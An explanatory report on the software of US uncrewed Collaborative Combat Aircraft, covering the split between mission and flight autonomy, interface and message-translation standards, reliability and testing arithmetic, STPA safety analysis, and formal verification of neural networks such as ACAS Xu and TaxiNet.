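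Hand-written rules now tend to be used for narrower tasks, which suit them better. Rules of engagement are a commander's instructions on when forces may attack, and many already read like if-then statements. The F-35's fusion software includes a rules-of-engagement assistant that the pilot can program. According to Lemons and colleagues, it checks whether the sensor evidence and confidence for a track meet the conditions for declaring an identity. Similar rules can check a learned planner's output, for example by rejecting any route through a no-fly zone, however the planner produced it.

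A rule like this is easy to check, but it can fail if the information it uses is wrong. The rule "Never attack a track labelled friendly" doesn't protect a friendly aircraft that the recogniser has labelled hostile. The no-fly rule is more reliable, since the jet's own position is usually much easier to establish than another aircraft's identity.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

The software on Collaborative Combat Aircraft has two layers. The upper layer, mission autonomy, chooses tactics and tasks. The lower layer, flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows a commanded path. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) places take-off, landing and preplanned routes under flight autonomy, and Shield AI's rerouting around no-fly zones under mission autonomy.

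*Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022) preferred three categories: core flying functions, mission functions such as managing sensors, and teaming functions for working with other aircraft. The third category is useful because a jet could search well alone and still work poorly with other aircraft. In the Air Force's scheme, the mission software handles most of the teamwork. For instance, Shield AI's production contract covers several autonomous aircraft operating together under human supervision, according to Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* (2026).

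Every supplier of mission software has to follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that specifies the interface through which mission software and an aircraft exchange data. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* reported that a consortium has produced a development kit for the software companies and that the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating the mission and flight software. In principle, an order to search an area goes from the fighter to the mission software, which chooses a route and sends it across the interface. The flight software then flies the route if the aircraft can do so safely.

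The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) announced the first pairings of autonomy software and aircraft in February. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software went on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind went on Anduril's YFQ-44A. General Atomics said that Sidekick controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), a person at a ground station switched the software on and sent it commands throughout the flight. The flight therefore showed that the jet could carry out orders, but not that it could manage a mission by itself.

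A more direct test of the interface came on 24 February, when a YFQ-44A changed mission software in the air. According to Anduril's statement in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), the jet took off and flew to a designated point, where Hivemind took over for a series of tests. Anduril's own software, Lattice, then repeated those tests before the jet returned to land. This is better evidence than a simple handover would have been, because two independently written programs did the same work through the same interface.

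The evidence that one program can move between different aircraft is more mixed. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the government's page on the standard, lists Sidekick and Hivemind as each having flown prototypes from both makers. But a Shield AI official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, that the Air Force had paired the company with Anduril for flight and that Hivemind flew the General Atomics jet in simulation. The official's account is more specific and probably safer to rely on for that stage of the programme. Hivemind has also flown other companies' aircraft, including Northrop Grumman's Model 437, where it handed control back to Northrop's own software in flight.

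Speed is the main attraction. An Air Force official told Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, that replacing an operator's interface had once taken four months and now took under five hours. That was in a laboratory, and it covers only connecting the software, not finding out whether the new combination works well. Mission software moved to a different jet still needs data on how tightly the jet turns, how fast it burns fuel and what its sensors can detect.

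Separating the two kinds of software also lets the Air Force update mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. This is useful because the Air Force can change a search pattern, for example, without recertifying the whole aircraft. But airworthiness only covers whether the aircraft can fly safely, so a jet with faulty mission software could still fly safely to the wrong place and report the wrong aircraft.

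Pilots have now used the whole arrangement in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an Anduril jet in October.

### Translating between message formats

Alongside A-GRA, the Air Force has a message standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface, which sets common definitions for commands and data about the situation. STITCHES, the translation software from DARPA's SoSITE programme, instead lets each system keep its own format.

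If 20 systems each use their own format, translating directly between every pair takes 20 × 19 = 380 one-way translators. A common standard cuts this to 40, one into the standard and one out of it for each system, but it requires the slow agreement that Shaw complained about. Fortunato, in *STITCHES*, described a way to keep the number low without that agreement. Engineers link each new format to at least one existing format, and software finds a chain of links between any two. For 20 formats, this takes as few as 38 one-way translators.

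Fortunato's slides illustrate this with clocks. A tracker's time is the sensor's time minus 17, and a display's time is the sensor's time minus 36. Nobody has written a translation from the tracker to the display, so the software finds a route through the sensor's format. It adds 17 and then subtracts 36, turning a tracker time of 100 into 117 and then 81. It then simplifies the combined steps and generates program code for that connection. Preparing a system for STITCHES takes days and is done once per version. Building a new combination takes hours.

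In most of Fortunato's tests, the translations took only about 1 to 2 milliseconds, but both ends were on the same workstation, so there was no network delay, and the security checks were switched off. Those checks matter in use. STITCHES can attach a monitor to a connection that tests each message against known properties and blocks any that fail, which keeps bad data out but leaves the receiver without that message.

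Chains can also lose information. If a new radar adds a detailed signature of each object to its messages, STITCHES can remove the signature so that an old tracker can still read the messages. But if messages can only reach a new tracker by first being converted to the old format, they lose the signature too, even though both the radar and the new tracker could use it. Engineers then have to write a more direct link to preserve it.

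### Agreeing on what a message means

STITCHES assumes that the systems already have compatible information and differ only in how they express it. This assumption is reasonable for clock readings, but less so for judgements. The U.S. Air Force's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell*, a guide to one of its standards for connecting equipment, says that the standard enables "Plug and Talk" but does not guarantee "Plug and Play". Engineers still have to fit the systems together.

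Suppose the ground radar's software labels an aircraft "hostile" if it came from enemy territory and did not answer an IFF question, while the fighter's software uses that label only after two different sensors have identified an enemy type. If a translator copies "hostile" from one message to the other, the message will pass every format check. The fighter's pilot will then see a label that appears to rest on two sensor identifications but is based only on the aircraft's flight path and its failure to answer IFF. If the fighter's rules of engagement depend on that label, they will apply to an aircraft they were never meant to cover.

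One remedy is to translate the radar's "hostile" into a weaker label on the fighter, such as "suspect". Another is to send the evidence along with the label, so that the fighter's software can apply its own criteria. This takes more radio capacity, and a receiver can use only the evidence it was designed to handle. In STITCHES, people from the two sides have to agree on each link, which gives them a chance to notice the difference. But they may not be involved when their link is later combined with several others in a chain.

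Systems can also attach different meanings to the same kind of number. One system may record the time when its sensor measured a position, and another the time when it sent the message, both in the same format. If the two times are two seconds apart and a receiving system confuses them, it will misplace an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second by 600 metres.

### When the link is lost, late or contradictory

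Radio links are not continuous, so a jet needs a rule for how long a silence must last before it treats the link as lost. A short limit will make it abandon tasks during brief interruptions, while a long one may leave it following orders that the pilot wants to cancel. After the limit, it could finish its current task, wait at an agreed point or fly home. The right choice depends on the task. A jet searching empty airspace can reasonably carry on, but one on its way to an attack that nobody has approved should not treat silence as approval.

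The others also need to know which choice it made. If the forward jet has turned for home but the fighter's display still shows it searching, nobody knows that part of the sky has no sensor on it. A rule agreed before take-off helps, because the fighter's software can then predict what the jet will do. STITCHES can switch a formation to a backup arrangement, such as giving a tracker a second radar when it loses its first, but something else has to order the switch. Fortunato acknowledged that the version at the time did not handle the transition itself robustly.

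Late data is often still useful because software can estimate an aircraft's current position from its last known position, speed and direction. If the aircraft turns, though, the error grows roughly with the square of the delay. An aircraft accelerating sideways at 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration due to gravity, will be roughly 60 metres from its predicted position after two seconds and 1,500 metres after ten.

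Late approvals are more dangerous than late position reports. If the pilot approves an attack on track 12, but the fusion software merges two tracks and gives the number 12 to a different aircraft before the message arrives, the receiving jet could attack the wrong aircraft. An approval therefore needs an expiry time and enough description of the target for the receiving jet to check that the track still matches it.

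When reports disagree about whether an object is friendly or hostile, the software can't average them as it might average two positions. It can instead keep both possibilities open, lower its confidence and request another sensor reading, as the F-35's fusion loop does when a track lacks information. A cautious rule checker would report "not met" until the conflict is resolved.

Contradictory orders need a different remedy. If the pilot tells the forward jet to hold and the command post tells it to continue, a fixed ranking of authority can settle which order counts. If the same person sends conflicting orders, numbering the messages can show which is the latest. Neither method helps if the order to hold never arrives.

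## Why reliable parts can make an unreliable whole

The task in the previous section had seven steps up to the launch of a missile: detect, recognise, fuse, plan, fly, approve and engage. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. If the attack needs all seven, it will succeed about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). For the attack to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.3% of the time.

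The 95% is an invented figure, and the result depends on the assumptions, though independence matters less than one might expect. The attack would work 95% of the time if all the failures fell on the same missions, and 65% of the time if no two fell on the same mission. Any other pattern gives a result in between.

It is riskier to assume that each step still works 95% of the time once it is joined to the others. A planner might choose well 95% of the time when testers give it accurate tracks, but much less often when it gets them from real fusion software. The attack could then succeed less than 65% of the time. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions under which engineers can safely analyse a system part by part. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops between them, and engineers must be able to examine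 their interactions one pair of parts at a time. Leveson and Thomas think that these conditions were close enough to true for older electromechanical systems, but that software has made them much less true.

To show that a whole system has fewer than one accident per million hours, engineers would have to operate it unverified for a very long time. They therefore divide the target into separate reliability targets for the sensors, controls and other parts. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) describe this practice in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* and call for research on how to check that meeting these smaller targets ensures that the whole system meets the original one.

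### Spare routes and shared causes

The mathematical case for the kill web is that a network can be much more reliable than a chain. If two sensors each detect an aircraft 90% of the time, and they fail independently, both will miss it only 1% of the time. If each of the attack's seven steps has two independent ways to succeed, each 95% reliable, the step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole attack about 98% of the time.

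Here, though, independence matters a great deal. Suppose jamming or a fault in shared software disables both sensors in 5% of missions. The pair then works in 99% of the remaining missions, or about 94% of all missions. A third sensor of the same kind would raise this only to about 94.9%, and adding more could never raise it above 95%. A different kind of sensor, immune to the shared cause, would help much more.

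The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each sensor reports a nonexistent aircraft in 2% of missions, and the fusion software accepts a report from either one, the pair produces a false alarm in about 4% of missions.

Shared causes are especially hard to rule out in software. Two copies of the same program with the same inputs will usually make the same mistake. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and let the programs vote, but these programs can still fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 separately written versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who write programs separately still tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

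Whether parts fail independently matters greatly when engineers rely on independence to justify a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered three voting programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the programs run once a second and fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

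*Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that separate programs can still be expected to improve somewhat on a single version. Two jets with mission software from different companies would probably make the same mistake less often than two jets with identical software, but multiplying their failure rates would not give a reliable estimate of the chance that both fail. For instance, both companies have to follow the Air Force's A-GRA standard, so an error in the standard could affect both.

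### How much testing it takes

Suppose testers want to show that a formation fails less than once in 1,000 missions. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of flying *n* missions without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 missions. After 3,000 missions without a failure, the testers can therefore claim 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. This means that a formation that fails at least that often would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

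At two joint missions a day and 250 flying days a year, 3,000 missions would take six years. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 missions.

The missions must also represent the conditions the claim covers. The failure rate must stay constant, testers must notice every failure, and the missions must be independent of each other. Ten similar missions flown by one crew in a week may provide less evidence than ten independent trials. In the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

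Operational records also need enough detail to support a safety assessment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that show a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It finds that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

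Strictly speaking, the evidence from the 3,000 missions applies only to the software used in them. If an update changes how the jets behave, testers may have to start again. A formation with ten constituents, each of which can run any of three software versions, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations of versions. Testing every combination 3,000 times would take about 177 million missions.

No air force would try this, and none needs to allow most of the combinations. An air force could require every aircraft to update on the same day, although an ally might not update its radar then. Testers can also concentrate on pairs of versions from different constituents. Ten constituents with three versions each have only 405 such pairs, and a couple of dozen well-chosen combinations can include all of them.

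However, some faults involve three members. The double counting of the ground radar's report, described in the previous section, happens only when the radar, the forward jet and the fighter are all present, so testing any two of them would never reveal it.

### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli considered a much stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system this reliable would run for 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

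Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers measure how quickly a program improves as they fix its bugs and then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a target that testing can reach or stop claiming that experiments show they met the original one. Littlewood and Strigini also examined the limits of validating such systems in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

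Regulators expect a failure rate of roughly one in a billion from airliners, but an air force that can accept losing an uncrewed jet has no reason to demand that for every fault. Jets that failed to complete one search in 1,000 would still be extremely useful, but the same rate would be terrible for attacks on friendly aircraft. If 500 jets each flew 100 sorties a year, one attack per 1,000 sorties would mean 50 a year. Bringing the number below one a year would require a rate under 1 in 50,000, and showing that by testing alone would take about 150,000 sorties without one. So Butler and Finelli's argument applies mainly to rare disasters, and much less to ordinary mission failures.

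### Using what engineers already know

One reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a record of success with similar designs, or a mathematical proof that a simple safety monitor works. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious way to combine such evidence with test results in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation then uses the least favourable case consistent with that belief.

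Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. After *n* trials without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 830 trials, instead of 3,000. One who starts with only 10% needs about 5,700. Strong earlier evidence should reduce the number of trials needed and weak evidence should increase it, but the result then depends heavily on where the 90% came from. That figure would be hard to justify for a new formation, which has few similar predecessors.

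The same approach can carry some evidence over to a new version. In one of Zhao and colleagues' driving examples, a self-driving car drives 69 million miles without a death and then receives a software update. To make the same safety claim for the new version, an assessor who is 99% confident that it is no worse needs another 19 million miles, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

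A change in surroundings also reduces the value of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. In its example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. An air force moving from peacetime exercises to war would have little basis for claiming that the new conditions are no worse.

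Another reply is to begin with limited use and expand it gradually. This is partly a response to a problem described in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify but only large-scale use can resolve it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, proposed making a smaller claim, such as a 90% chance that a fleet will get through the next year without an accident. Each accident-free period supports a claim about a longer one. A growing fleet uses up the permitted amount of operation faster, so the method also limits how quickly the fleet should grow.

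This suits peacetime flying quite well, and the Air Force's experimental squadron could use it to decide when to try harder exercises. It works less well for combat because an enemy may attack the whole fleet at once, before the Air Force has built up experience.

Even a careful safety argument can be wrong, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) calculates how much this matters. Suppose that assessors are 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in a billion uses, and that, if they are wrong, it fails no more than once in 1,000. The lowest failure probability they can claim is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, so proving a rate even lower than one in a billion would barely reduce it.

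### When correct systems make each other worse

The calculations so far cover only failures of individual parts, but two systems that both work as designed can also cause trouble by reacting to each other.

Suppose two uncrewed jets are meant to fly side by side, 1,000 metres apart. Each measures the gap and moves sideways to correct any error, but its software moves it by 120% of the error. This overcorrection is harmless in a test where the other jet flies straight. If the gap is 100 metres too wide, the first correction makes it 20 metres too narrow, the next makes it 4 metres too wide, and the error soon disappears.

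When both jets run this software and correct at the same moment, the gap changes by 240% of the error. The table shows the error in metres, where a negative number means the jets are too close.

| Corrections made | One jet corrects | Both correct together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −20 | −140 |
| 2 | 4 | 196 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −274 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 384 |

Each correction now makes the next error 1.4 times as large as the last. At the seventh correction, the error would exceed the 1,000 metres that should separate the jets. A collision-avoidance system should act before then, but it would be one more system reacting to the same gap.

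If each jet corrects a fraction *g* of the error, one jet alone will settle as long as *g* is between 0 and 2, but two jets correcting at the same time will settle only if *g* is between 0 and 1. Jets with *g* between 1 and 2 will therefore fail in formation even though each passes the solo test. If the jets took turns instead, the error would shrink with every correction, so the result of a joint trial could depend on whether their clocks happened to coincide.

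This problem is easy to fix once engineers know about it. They could tell one jet to hold its course, or have each jet correct 60% of the error, which works whether one jet makes the correction or both do. Control engineers have analysed such loops for decades. But when a formation uses software from several companies, it is hard to find all the loops, especially those that run through a shared track or a pilot's decision.

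### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help because they add more parts that can interact.

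A formation searching empty airspace is loosely coupled, since a false track wastes only a few minutes and some fuel. The coupling is tighter during an attack, when people may have only seconds to notice that a track is wrong, as with the Patriot missile crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Perrow's theory therefore favours designs that allow more time, or that let each aircraft work alone if the shared picture looks wrong. The theory is hard to test, however, because Perrow gave no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and a long period without an accident can always be attributed to luck.

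In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to defy this pessimism, including the crews of aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* traces their interest to the problem of learning by trial and error when "the first error was the last trial". The best of these organisations were "nearly error free" despite doing risky work under time pressure. They had different lines of authority for routine work, busy periods and emergencies. They also trained constantly and encouraged people to report small problems.

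These habits would probably help the crews who fly with uncrewed jets. But the researchers picked organisations with good records, so their work cannot show how many others had the same habits and still had accidents. The habits also depend on people having enough time and information to notice a problem, and a pilot who sees only the fused track may have neither.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagrees with both schools. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticises them for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety. A jet that never leaves the ground is safe but can't do its job, while one that reliably attacks whatever its recogniser labels hostile is unsafe if the label is wrong.

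Leveson treats safety as a control problem. People and software have to keep the system within safe limits by issuing commands and receiving feedback. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. Leveson and Thomas give the example of US Navy aircraft that were transporting missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, and the software was designed to substitute another missile when the chosen one was badly placed, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this feature.

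NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in a similar way, according to Leveson and Thomas. Its legs vibrated when they unfolded, its sensors reported this as a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes this as a case of a controller with a wrong "process model", meaning its internal estimate of what is happening. Shutting down the engines would have been right if the spacecraft had already landed.

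Of the three approaches, Leveson's gives engineers the most to do before anything goes wrong, and it doesn't require them to decide first whether accidents are inevitable.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The table applies its four steps to the late approval of an attack on track 12, described in the previous section.

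| Step | What analysts do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the purpose | List the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would rule those hazards out | Loss: a friendly aircraft. Hazard: the formation attacks an aircraft that nobody approved. Constraint: it must attack only the aircraft that the pilot approved |
| Model the control structure | Draw who commands whom and what feedback they receive | The pilot sends approvals to the jet's mission software, which sends back tracks and status |
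| Identify unsafe control actions | Ask when giving, withholding or mistiming each command could cause a hazard | The approval arrives after track 12 has become another aircraft |
| Identify loss scenarios | Ask why someone would give an unsafe command, or why a safe one would not work | The display was two seconds behind, and the message contained only a track number |

The analysis then produces requirements, such as an expiry time for approvals. It could also catch the two jets' spacing problem, because the control structure would show two controllers correcting the same gap. It needs no failure probabilities, and analysts can begin before anyone has built an aircraft.

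Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA identified all the scenarios those methods did, and more, at a lower cost. They helped develop STPA, so their judgement is not independent, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent more accidents. The results also depend on the analysts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) introduced a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because beginners could get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Even a thorough analysis will miss any control loop that the analysts left out of their diagram.

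### What theory predicts and what it cannot put a number on

Theory predicts fairly definitely where problems will appear. Each additional similar sensor should help less than the last, until shared causes account for most of the remaining failures. Joint trials should reveal faults that separate tests missed, particularly after one member's software changes and when members react to each other quickly.

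It is much less useful for predicting how often these faults will occur. In the two-sensor example, the pair works 98% of the time if a shared cause disables both sensors in 1% of missions, 94% if it does so in 5%, and 79% if it does so in 20%. The formula is the same each time, and only evidence from realistic conditions can show which shared-failure rate to use.

An enemy makes it harder to estimate how often both sensors will fail. Butler and Finelli could treat software failures as random because a program's inputs arrive unpredictably, even though it responds to each one in a fixed way. In combat, the enemy can choose some of the inputs. If the enemy finds one that disables both sensors, a fault that appeared in 1% of exercises could appear in most missions.

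Researchers disagree about whether a theory of complex adaptive systems would help. Leveson and Thomas consider basic systems theory sufficient for engineering and would reserve complexity theory for studying nature and social organisations. Johnson and colleagues at Sandia argued in 2012 that adaptation is present wherever there is an adversary, and that engineers who ignore it will let the adversary stay ahead. But they thought the science was young and had too little contact with real systems, and they called for fundamentally new modelling methods.

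## What mathematical proof and in-flight monitoring can guarantee

Testing can only sample what a system does, and finding the rarest failures would take more test flights than anyone could make. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a stated range. In this approach, known as formal verification, engineers write a precise description of the system, called a model, and a precise statement of what the system must always or never do, called a property. A program then searches for a proof that the model has the property. If the property is false, the program may find a counterexample, a specific input that breaks it. The program may also run out of time before finding either.

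Suppose an artificial neuron outputs *x* − 2 when its input *x* is above 2, and 0 otherwise. We can prove the property that its output never exceeds 5 for inputs from 0 to 6 by checking two cases, even though that range contains infinitely many inputs. For inputs up to 2, the output is 0, and for inputs above 2, it is at most 6 − 2 = 4. If the range extends to 8, an input of 8 is a counterexample because it gives an output of 6.

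Leahy and colleagues note that for many complex systems, engineers have to verify a model because they cannot verify the system itself. A proof then applies only to the model, and somebody still has to check that the model matches the system.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an uncrewed aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the main danger, which is that a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the other one.

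The early design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary.

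Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so an untested input between two tested ones could still produce an error. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore tried to prove ten properties of the networks. Some properties applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one, which made 171 checks in all.

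| Property | Proved | Violated | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each for a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |
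| Total | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The 35 violations in the second row were harmless. They occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, which the researchers decided was acceptable. The fault lay in the property being checked, so verification had exposed a failure of validation. The other violation was a real error. It confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

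The proofs were slow. Each network has 300 neurons like the one in the example above, and each neuron can be on or off, so in principle there are 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues' program avoided most of them, because fixing about a tenth of the neurons as on or off was often enough to determine the rest. Even so, the 41 proofs in the first row took more than four days of computing, and one proof about a single network took 50 hours.

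These properties also cover only one piece of advice at a time. Proving them does not show that an aircraft following the advice from start to finish will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### What has become possible since 2017

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 checks, each limited to about two minutes. The original runs took from seconds to days.

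The networks have grown too. An ACAS Xu network has roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers, while the 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million. But the properties checked for the larger networks are much narrower. For the image classifier, the property is that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture cannot change its label. If the picture shows an aircraft, a proof covers slightly altered copies of that picture, but not pictures of the same aircraft from another angle or behind cloud.

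Newer neural network designs are harder to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Their benchmark for vision transformers, a common type of image network, uses versions with only two or three layers. These label about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly and would be useless for identifying aircraft.

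Some aviation tasks suit the method better. Collins Aerospace, one of the companies writing mission software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. One type of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges. Engineers can specify this requirement exactly, whereas they cannot specify exactly what an enemy fighter looks like.

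Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Under the competition's rules before 2026, rounding tolerances could in principle allow two contradictory answers to count as correct. Some verifiers now write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways to shorten these proofs, including on ACAS Xu.

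Knowing how likely a violation is can also help. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability for ACAS Xu networks. The bounds depend on how often each kind of encounter occurs, which air traffic records might show for peacetime but not for combat.

### Proving a whole from its parts

No verifier could handle the software of five aircraft and ground stations as one model, so engineers divide the job using assume-guarantee reasoning. They prove that each part meets its specification provided that the parts it interacts with meet theirs, and then combine the results.

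For example, two uncrewed jets fly side by side and must stay at least 200 metres apart. The left jet is guaranteed to turn away when the reported gap falls to 300 metres, and needs another 40 metres to stop the gap from closing. The right jet is guaranteed never to drift towards it faster than 50 metres per second, and the data link is guaranteed to deliver position reports that are never more than one second old. In the worst case, the true gap is 50 metres smaller than reported when the left jet starts to turn, so it shrinks to 300 − 50 − 40 = 210 metres, which is still above the minimum.

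Now jamming delays the reports by three seconds. The worst case becomes 300 − 150 − 40 = 110 metres, although both jets have behaved as promised. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees that the jets stay 200 metres apart only *if* the reports are fresh, and on this flight they are not. The jets may still be far apart, because the right one may not be drifting at all, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Any other proof that relied on the 200 metres, such as one about where the fighter can safely fly, no longer applies to this flight either.

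Guarantees that depend on each other may not prevent what they are meant to rule out. If each jet is guaranteed to hold its course only as long as the other does, both could turn at the same moment without violating either guarantee. Engineers usually avoid this by starting the jets from a safe position and making each guarantee depend only on what the other jet has done up to the previous moment.

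Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, found that a software copilot they had written for an air taxi did not meet its specification. The copilot compared three position sensors, warned the pilot if one seemed unreliable and recommended another. The researchers proved several properties of the pilot and copilot as a team, such as that the aircraft would keep using a sensor if the pilot rejected the warning. The specification required the copilot to check that the replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it, but the program did not do this.

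They found the error by comparing the program with the specification, a step that a proof about the specification alone would not have required. They also found that one wrongly declared variable had let false properties pass as proved. The proof assumed that the pilot would respond to every warning. They left late or missing responses for future work, though these are quite likely in an emergency.

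In a military formation, different companies and even countries may be responsible for the promises. Interface standards could record these promises, such as how often an ally's radar sends reports, but someone still has to check them after every update.

### Working out what a camera must get right

Cameras pose a harder problem because nobody can write an exact model of everything a camera might see. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues left the camera and its neural network out of the model and calculated what the network would have to get right for the rest of the system to be safe.

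Their example was an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a picture to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. In the simplest version, the researchers divided position and heading into three ranges each, giving nine possible estimates.

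If the aircraft is far to the right and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are safe because they all make the controller turn left, even though only one is correct. Knowing which estimates are safe gives engineers a more useful target than accuracy alone, because it separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. The method also worked with finer divisions. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the computer took about 82 seconds to reduce it to an assumption with 301 states.

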